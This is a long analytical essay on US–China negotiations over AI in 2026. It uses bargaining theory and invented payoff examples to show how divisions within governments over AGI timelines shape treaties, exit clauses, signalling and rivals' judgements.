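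Trump and Xi met in Washington four days later. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would next meet by November, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each government would tell the other. On 10 November Bessent said in a speech that he also expected the two countries to swap methods of testing advanced models before release. He wanted the dialogue to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

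The leaders met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. In the same interview he narrowed this to "major" military actions, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese state news agency's vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would go further than that agreement, but Xi's words might not.

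These agreements require little of either side, which helps to explain why the two governments could reach them. Suppose an alert channel lowers the invented government's payoff by 0.1 but averts a loss of 2 if the milestone arrives. It is worth 1.1 to the intelligence service, 0.5 to the military and nothing to the ministry. None of them has a reason to veto it, even though they still disagree about the date. A cap on computing power would be harder to agree on. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

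Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, had predicted most of this in July. Asia Times quotes him as expecting "a handful of toothless risk management clauses". He also thought Trump was courting China because of the November midterm elections and would be more hostile afterwards. On 16 November, 13 days after the vote, the Commerce Department did restrict Chinese firms' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. But the timing has another explanation. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was at the centre of a scandal over a relationship with an alleged Chinese agent and resigned that month.

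Bessent and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, also quarrelled over chip restrictions. Bessent played this down after Shenzhen, saying that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions" (AsiaOne). If that is true, the president decides chip policy, and the departments' differences matter only as far as they influence him.

Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. By then Trump will face a new Congress.

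### What the midterm elections changed

Democrats won nine Republican Senate seats in November 2026 and will hold the chamber by 56 to 44 from January, according to KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026). They also won the House, where they had 254 seats to the Republicans' 162 with 19 races undecided, according to Yeni Safak's *Democrats expand House control as more midterm races called* (November 2026). From 3 January they will choose the committee chairs and decide what comes to a vote.

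The election result changes less for a formal treaty than one might think, because either party could block a treaty alone before the election and still can. A treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote, so 34 votes are enough to block it. A treaty backed by every Republican would have needed 14 Democrats in the old Senate and will need 23 in the new one. A treaty backed by every Democrat would have needed 20 Republicans and will now need 11.

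The pivotal senator on an AI treaty is the 67th when all 100 are ranked from most to least by how much they would concede for one. If Democrats were generally more willing to concede, that senator would have been the 20th most willing Republican before the election and would be the 11th most willing afterwards, so the election may have moved the pivotal vote towards a treaty. But AI doesn't divide the parties as neatly as taxes do, and the defeated Republicans may have been among the more willing ones.

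Presidents often make executive agreements to avoid needing a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The alert channel and the dialogue look like executive agreements. An opposing Congress can still refuse to fund such an agreement, hold hearings on it or pass a law against it. Trump could veto the law. Even if Democrats won all 19 undecided races, they would be 17 short of the 290 House votes needed to override him with every member voting.

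Putnam described another way to get reluctant legislators to consent, by putting something they want into the same package. George Chen, a consultant quoted by The Straits Times, thinks a deal to sell more farm goods to China would help Trump at home after Republican losses in agricultural states. A senator from such a state who has no view about AGI could support an agreement on testing AI if it came with large soybean purchases, without anyone having to persuade him about timelines. But China could then undo the AI deal's Senate support by buying fewer soybeans.

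China's formal procedure is rarely an obstacle, because the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress approves treaties that the leadership has already accepted. The real bargaining happens earlier, among the ministries and Party bodies, where foreigners can't see how support is divided.

### When the belief changes after signing

The belief behind an agreement can change with the government, or it can prove wrong. Both happened to the Agreed Framework, which the Clinton administration signed with North Korea in October 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. Some American officials reportedly accepted the terms because they expected the North Korean government to collapse before the reactors were complete. Republicans won both houses of Congress less than three weeks after the signing, and the new Congress was slow to pay for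 the oil. The North Korean government did not collapse, the reactors fell years behind schedule, and the agreement broke down in 2002.

A government will concede less if it expects its successor to abandon the treaty. Trump's term ends in January 2029. If the yearly chance of arrival is constant, the invented intelligence service's 60% divides into about 37% for 2027–2028 and 23% for 2029–2030. Suppose the service expects the next president to abandon the treaty, as Trump abandoned the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, three years after Obama made it. The treaty then covers only the 37%. If the government still has to bear the full cost of 2 at the start, the service's maximum concession falls from 4 to about 1.7, so the rival that needs 2 can no longer get a deal from anyone.

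A state can change its mind about a treaty more easily than it can leave one. Finke sets out the relevant articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which the United States has signed but never ratified, though it treats many of the rules as binding custom. A state may leave a treaty as the text provides or if all the parties consent. If the text has no provision for leaving, a state usually can't leave unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A fundamental change of circumstances justifies leaving only if the parties did not foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do.

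A revised forecast would probably fail these tests. Suppose a government signed a treaty capping computing power when its experts put the chance of arrival by 2030 at 60%, and two years later they put it at 10%. The parties knew when they signed that AI forecasts could be wrong, and the cap requires the same restraint as before. Finke thinks the case would be stronger if a country outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

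For that reason, Finke would let members withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began building. Only 28% of 86 agreements in an earlier study had notice periods of four months or less. Officials with different timelines would judge this period differently. On the invented estimates, the chance that the milestone arrives in any given four months is about 7% for the intelligence service and 0.4% for the economic ministry. The service therefore has much more reason to worry about being bound during the notice period, and about having so little warning if the rival withdrew.

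A fixed term avoids arguments about whether the world has changed, but it has drawbacks. Finke warns that AI companies that expect the limits to lapse would spend the last part of the term preparing for a burst of development, and that everyone with a stake in the renewal would concentrate their lobbying on one date.

How the parties spread the costs over time may matter more than the exit clause. Suppose the intelligence service decides, and the government accepts a treaty that costs 4 in total, including a concession of 2. Two years later the milestone has not arrived, and a new president shares the military's estimate, which gives about a 16% chance of arrival in the remaining two years. By that estimate, staying in the treaty averts an expected loss of 1.6. If her country pays 1 a year, staying costs 2, so she leaves. If her predecessor paid all 4 at the start, staying costs nothing more,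 so she keeps a treaty she would not have signed. The drawback of paying at the start is that the rival already has its payment, so it loses less by cheating.

### Agencies that agree across the border

Putnam's two levels leave out the people who bypass both. In 1974 the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye described "transgovernmental relations", direct dealings between parts of different governments that their leaders do not closely control. Agencies that do the same job in different countries may agree with each other more than with their colleagues at home, and may join forces against those colleagues.

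The American and British air forces both wanted Skybolt, a bomber-launched missile that the United States was developing. Supporters in the American air force could argue that cancelling it would let down an ally that had built its nuclear plans around it. McNamara, the defence secretary, cancelled it in 1962 anyway, because he thought it expensive and unreliable. He had the president's support, so the two air forces couldn't overrule him. Britain bought Polaris missiles instead, and its navy took over the nuclear role from its air force.

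Agencies have done better on matters that leaders were happy to leave to them. In 1988 bank supervisors from about a dozen rich countries agreed in Basel on how much capital banks must hold, and they applied the rules through national regulations, without a treaty. Testing AI models could become another such matter. The technical talks China wants and Bessent's plan to swap testing methods would both bring together people who measure how fast the newest models improve.

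Suppose the AI testers in both countries put a 60% chance on the milestone arriving by the end of 2030, and both finance ministries put it at 5%. A model with one timeline per country might average these to 32.5% for each and show the two countries in complete agreement. But the testers in each country would agree with the other country's testers and disagree with their own finance ministry, so the most useful negotiation might be the one within each country.

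Scientists have sometimes carried a belief from one government to another. At the Pugwash conferences, private meetings that began in 1957, American scientists argued to their Soviet counterparts that missile defences would push each side to build more missiles. In 1967 McNamara put the same argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who thought it absurd to object to a defensive weapon. Five years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences. Soviet scientists may have helped persuade their leaders, though historians disagree about how much. The expense of a system that might not work was by itself a good reason to sign.

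Leaders have reasons to distrust such contacts. An American tester who tells her Chinese counterpart why she expects rapid progress may give away how the best models work. Congress can also forbid the meetings. Since 2011 the Wolf Amendment has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China without special clearance. The new Congress could apply the same rule to Commerce's AI testing centre, and Trump could lose the technical half of his dialogue with Xi by signing a spending bill he wants for other reasons.

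## How does a rival judge what a divided government believes?

A government learns about another mostly from outside, through speeches, ambassadors and spies, and it probably sees the other as more united than it is. In his 1968 article *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Robert Jervis proposed that people in one government tend to see other governments' behaviour as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is.

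He thought the cause was familiarity. Officials know about the bargaining, misunderstandings and ignored instructions behind their own policies, but they see only the policy that another government ends up with. So they find a rational explanation for it, even though they know that no such explanation would fit their own side.

In the late 1880s the American and German governments were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's actions were official policy, so each grew more suspicious of the other.

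Foreign governments' judgements also depend on which officials they meet. In 1918 the Allied governments wrongly thought that Japan was ready to intervene in Siberia without American agreement, as long as Britain and France agreed. Their ambassadors had mostly talked to the foreign minister, Motono, who was in the minority in Tokyo that favoured this. Governments that asked German diplomats about Nazi policy made a similar mistake, because the diplomats generally didn't know Hitler's plans or didn't sympathise with them.

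These cases illustrate the hypothesis but don't test it, because Jervis did not count the times outsiders judged a government correctly or imagined divisions that weren't there. But he noted the same pattern among people who know each other much better. Democrats and Republicans in the House of Representatives each tended to see the other party as more disciplined, so at least one was wrong.

On this reasoning, it matters that trade and finance officials led both delegations in the 2026 talks on AI, because each government may take the views of the other's officials for those of the whole state. A rival may also count companies as part of the state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its adversaries about AI, cites research on Chinese military writers who treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing system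 AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. Someone who thinks this way could mistake a chief executive's prediction of AGI by 2028 for the US government's forecast.

### A single actor of unknown type

A defender of the unitary-actor assumption can accept all of this. The rival can believe that the state is divided, as long as it recognises that somebody will accept or refuse its offer and that it doesn't know who.

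Bargaining theory can treat a divided government as a single actor whose "type" is its pivotal body. A player's type is the information or preferences that the other side can't see, such as how strong its army is. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay give each state a range of possible types and assume that both sides start with the same probabilities for them.

In the invented government, the intelligence service would concede at most 4 for an AI treaty, the military at most 1, and the economic ministry at most −1.5. Suppose the rival can make one take-it-or-leave-it demand. It thinks there is a 50% chance that the intelligence service is pivotal, a 30% chance that the military is, and a 20% chance that the economic ministry is.

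| Rival's demand | Who would accept | Chance of a deal | Average yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Intelligence service | 50% | 2 |
| 1.2 (the state's average) | Intelligence service | 50% | 0.6 |
| 1 | Intelligence service or military | 80% | 0.8 |
| −1.5 (the rival pays) | Any of the three | 100% | −1.5 |

The average, 1.2, is the worst of the three positive demands. The military would refuse it and the intelligence service would concede far more, so the rival fails as often as it would by demanding 4, and gets less than a third as much when it succeeds. The average would be the right demand only if the three bodies compensated one another, because together they could then accept up to about 1.2. So a rival can reasonably treat a divided state as one actor, but it shouldn't assume this actor holds the average belief.

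The best demand also depends on how much the rival would lose without a deal. In the table, failure is worth zero. If failure instead starts a race in which the rival loses 5, demanding 4 yields an average of −0.5 and demanding 1 yields −0.2, so the rival should demand 1. If it would lose more than 11.5, it should accept the economic ministry's terms, which guarantee a deal.

A state that doesn't know how strong its opponent is faces what theorists call the risk-return trade-off, because a smaller offer leaves it with more if accepted but is more likely to lead to war. Slantchev and Tarar use this trade-off in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* to explain how rational states can end up fighting. Suppose a state is negotiating over a prize worth 1, and war would cost each side 0.1. Its opponent would win a war with probability 0.6 if strong and 0.3 if weak, so a strong opponent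 accepts 0.5 or more and a weak one accepts 0.2 or more. Offering 0.5 guarantees peace. But if the state thinks the chance of a strong opponent is below 60%, it does better on average by offering 0.2 and risking war.

### When the pivotal body changes

For one decision, the unknown-type defence works well. It weakens when an agreement has to last, because the type may change after the signing.

If the invented government accepts a demand of 4, the rival learns that the intelligence service was pivotal on that day. If the service has a 25% chance each year of losing control of the issue for good, the chance that it is still in control is 56% after two years and 32% after four.

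Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage from AI to destroy them. Standard models assume that a state's type, such as restrained or aggressive, stays fixed, but governments change their personnel, and officials change their aims. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. In their model, a restrained government turns aggressive with some probability before it gains the advantage. The rival holds back from a preventive war only if that probability is no higher than its loss from the war divided by its loss from being overpowered. If the rival would lose 2 from the war and 20 from being overpowered, it will tolerate a risk of at most 10%.

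A defender of the unitary actor can answer that a type could be a whole sequence, such as "intelligence service until January 2029, economic ministry afterwards". This still works mathematically, but it drops the standard model's assumption that the state knows its own type and might find a way to reveal it. Nobody in the government knows who will be pivotal in 2029, so the government cannot signal this to the rival.

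The defence also works less well when several bodies act at once. Suppose the ministry writes a budget that makes sense if the chance of AI by 2030 is 5%, the military deploys forces as if it were 30%, and the intelligence service runs negotiations as if it were 60%. A rival that looked for a single belief behind all three decisions would misread at least two of them, and would do better to treat the state as three actors.

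Some commitments would bind whichever body makes the decision later. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that it might lose them if it broke its word. Their main worry is that a loss that looks enormous today could seem trivial to a state that powerful AI had made much richer.

### Can optimism on both sides cause a war?

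The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually start when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Suppose two states are disputing a prize, and each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning a war that would do it damage worth 10% of the prize. Each will then refuse any settlement that gives it less than 60% of the prize, and no settlement can give both that much. This explanation, known as mutual optimism, could apply to AI if officials in Washington and Beijing each thought their own country would probably reach AGI first.

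In 2007 Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay published a proof that mutual optimism can't cause war between rational states in a certain class of models. *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (Fey and Ramsay 2011) restates the proof's two main assumptions, which are that war happens only if both sides agree to fight, and that either side can have the peaceful settlement at any point, whatever anyone has done before.

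The reasoning is similar to the argument that two rational people with the same starting beliefs won't bet against each other. A state's decision to fight matters only if the other state has also decided to fight, so each state should estimate its chances of winning in those cases. If the two states started with the same probabilities, their average chances across those cases add up to 1. Their combined payoff would be 0.8 from war, after total losses of 0.2, and 1 from a settlement. At least one of them must therefore do better by settling, so it settles and there is no war.

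Slantchev and Tarar object that in these models a state can impose peace on an opponent who would rather fight, which real states can't do. In their own model, one state makes an offer to an opponent who may be strong or weak, as in the example with offers of 0.5 and 0.2. They call the state optimistic if it is confident enough in its opponent's weakness to make the low offer, and the opponent optimistic if it is strong. On these definitions, war occurs if and only if both sides are optimistic.

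Fey and Ramsay reply that "optimism" is misleading here, because the state making the offer is optimistic about whether the opponent will accept it, not about the war. The example supports them. If the state thinks there is a 40% chance that its opponent is strong, it puts its own chance of winning at 58%, so it expects 0.48 from war. A strong opponent expects 0.5. Both would prefer a split of 0.49 and 0.51 to fighting, so there is a bargaining range. The state makes the low offer anyway because it expects 0.6 on average from doing so. A strong opponent refuses the offer and fights.

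Fey and Ramsay say that mutual optimism exists in a bargaining model only when there is no range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. They show that if either side can start a war, war can occur without mutual optimism, and mutual optimism does not always lead to war. In one of their examples, war breaks out even though neither side is optimistic.

The dispute is partly about a word, but some arguments hold up worse than others if each state holds several beliefs. The 2007 proof is weakened most because it requires both sides to start from the same probabilities. If the bodies inside one government don't share starting beliefs, there is little reason to expect the pivotal bodies of two rival governments to share them. Each pivotal body could then be optimistic without secret information, and their estimates of their own side's chance of winning could add up to more than 1. A state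 would also learn less from its rival's willingness to fight, since that willingness might come from a military that wants a larger budget.

Slantchev and Tarar's mechanism holds up better when a government is divided. The state making the offer needs only a guess about who will accept it, and a divided opponent leaves it plenty of uncertainty. But Fey and Ramsay are right that the mechanism doesn't require optimism on both sides, and a divided government may make one-sided optimism more dangerous. Suppose each of three bodies has an independent 20% chance of badly overrating its country's strength. If any one of them can start a war, perhaps by sabotaging a rival's data centre, the chance that at least one is overconfident is 49%. If all three must agree, the chance that all are overconfident is under 1%.

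### When a state doesn't know what its rival knows

In their paper on uncertainty and incentives, Fey and Ramsay compare uncertainty about a rival's costs of war with uncertainty about its strength. If states are uncertain only about each other's costs, some ways of bargaining always keep the peace. If they are uncertain about each other's strength and the costs of war are low enough, every way of bargaining that lets either side refuse an agreement carries some risk of war. Uncertainty about strength is harder to deal with because a state's strength affects both sides' prospects, while its costs matter only to itself.

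Information about AI timelines is more like information about strength. If an intelligence service has good evidence that AI able to do most cognitive work will arrive by 2030, that evidence would change the rival's plans too. An economic ministry's dislike of lost profits is more like a private cost. A rival that meets a reluctant negotiator may not be able to tell whether he has evidence about AI or is just representing the ministry.

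War can occur even when both sides know all the facts about strength, if one of them doesn't know what the other knows. Suppose a country has successfully tested a new weapon that gives it a 60% chance of winning a war. Each side would again lose 0.1 by fighting, so a leader who knows that the weapon works will accept no less than 0.5. A leader who hasn't heard about the test thinks there is a 10% chance that the weapon works and puts her chance of winning at 33%, so she would accept 0.23.

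The rival's spies have found out that the weapon works, but they think it equally likely that the leader has and hasn't heard. If the rival offers her 0.5, it keeps 0.5. If it offers 0.23, she accepts if she hasn't heard, leaving the rival 0.77, and fights if she has, which is worth 0.3 to the rival. That averages 0.535, so the rival offers 0.23. She can't infer from the low offer that the weapon works, since the rival would offer the same if it didn't. If she has heard, they fight, although both knew the weapon worked and would have settled on 0.5 if the rival had known that she knew.

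Governments do misjudge what others know. Jervis mentions that American officials who knew about the U-2 spy flights over the Soviet Union may sometimes have misread Soviet messages because they wrongly assumed the sender knew about the flights too. The same happens within governments. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, Washington warned General Short, the army commander in Hawaii, to expect "hostile action". He took this to mean sabotage. Washington wrongly believed he had seen the intercepted Japanese messages that pointed to a surprise attack.

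AI could lead to the same sort of mistake. The National Security Agency's tests of new models are classified, so Chinese spies who obtained the results might not know whether the treasury secretary had seen them before he began negotiating.

In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis warns that deterrence policies are likely to misfire unless statesmen understand how their counterparts see the world. When the other government is divided, they also need to know which counterparts have seen which evidence.

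### What open opposition reveals

Public disagreement may help a rival. Schultz (1999), in *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform*, argues that opposition parties make a government's threats more informative. A government with little support for war can't easily hide this if its opponents gain by pointing it out, so it bluffs less often. If the opposition supports the threat, foreigners have a second source confirming it.

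Suppose half of the governments that make a threat are bluffing. A rival that knows only that a threat was made should then give it a 50% chance of being genuine. If opposition parties back every genuine threat and denounce four out of five bluffs, a threat they back is genuine 83% of the time.

Other scholars argue that democratic institutions mainly make war riskier for leaders, who may lose office over it, so foreigners should doubt a democracy's threats. Schultz tested the two ideas on military disputes between 1816 and 1980 by asking how often the threatened state responded with military action of its own. It did so less often when the threat came from a democracy, which supports his view that democracies' threats are more credible. The difference was as large as that between threats from minor and major powers. Schultz only tentatively ruled out another explanation, that democracies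 choose targets unlikely to resist.

Open dispute about AI could also help Beijing judge American threats and promises. From January 2027, Democrats will control Congress. If Trump threatened to race at full speed unless China accepted a limit on computing power, and Democratic leaders who want to slow AI down endorsed the threat, Beijing would have good reason to take it seriously. If they promised to block the funding, Beijing would have reason to doubt him. Opposition support would also make a promise more credible. If both parties backed an agreement on testing AI models, Beijing could worry less that the next president would abandon it.

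But Schultz's argument concerns what a government is willing to do, and expectations are harder to expose. Few opposition politicians see classified forecasts. The American disputes of 2026 were mostly about who should test new models, so a rival could learn something from them about which body might be pivotal but very little about anyone's timeline. A rival also can't infer an official's forecast from his policy position, because an official with a short timeline may want either a treaty or a race, depending on who he thinks would win.

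China has no legal opposition party to confirm or contradict what its leaders say, which may be one reason foreign analysts disagree so much about what Beijing wants from AI.

### Budgets, deployments and leaks

Rivals usually trust spending more than speeches, because a speech costs almost nothing. If all three bodies in the invented government would give the same speech about preparing for very capable AI, the rival learns nothing from hearing it.

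A programme to build power stations is more informative. Suppose it costs 1 and is worth 5 if such AI arrives by the end of 2030, whether or not there is a treaty. Its expected value after costs is then 2 to the intelligence service, 0.5 to the military and −0.75 to the economic ministry. Allowing for other motives, the rival thinks the government has a 95% chance of building the power stations if the service decides, 60% if the military does and 10% if the ministry does. If construction starts, the rival should raise its probability that the service decides from 50% to 70%, and demand 4 for the treaty with more confidence. If construction doesn't start, that probability falls to about 8%, and the rival does better by demanding 1.

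This gives the intelligence service a reason to cheat. It loses 2 by cancelling the power stations, but if the rival is fooled, the service saves 3 by conceding 1 for the treaty instead of 4. A rival that understands this will read less into the missing power stations. Patell and Guest find a similar problem with expensive gestures of restraint. An aggressive state gains even more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive attack, so it would be at least as willing to pay for the gesture.

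Observers also tend to overlook that evidence for their own theory may fit another one equally well. Jervis's example is the German invasion of Norway in 1940. The British and Norwegians had detected German ships moving towards Norway, but expected them to try to break out into the Atlantic. Both plans began with the same course, so each new sighting seemed to confirm what they already thought. Chip purchases are just as ambiguous as evidence of when a government expects AGI. A rival learns more from decisions that make sense only if AGI is near, such as cancelling a warship due in 2040 because AI would make it obsolete.

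Deployments also may not turn out as intended. In the first eighteen months of the Second World War, Britain and Germany both tried to limit their bombing to certain targets. The attempt failed partly because neither could bomb as accurately as it thought, so each did unintended damage. A military AI system that behaved in ways its commanders hadn't planned could similarly mislead a rival about their intentions.

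Leaks can reveal forecasts that no one would publish, but the leaker usually has a purpose. An official whose view has prevailed has less need to talk to reporters, so a leak that "the government" expects AGI by 2029 may come from the losing side of an argument. The rival would then learn only that someone holds this belief, and perhaps that this person doesn't have the deciding say. Stolen documents avoid some of this bias, though a classified estimate may still come from a single agency, and the leader may never have read it.

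Private conversations with officials are not necessarily more reliable, even when the officials are honest. Germany and Japan sometimes misinformed their own ambassadors to deceive their enemies more effectively.
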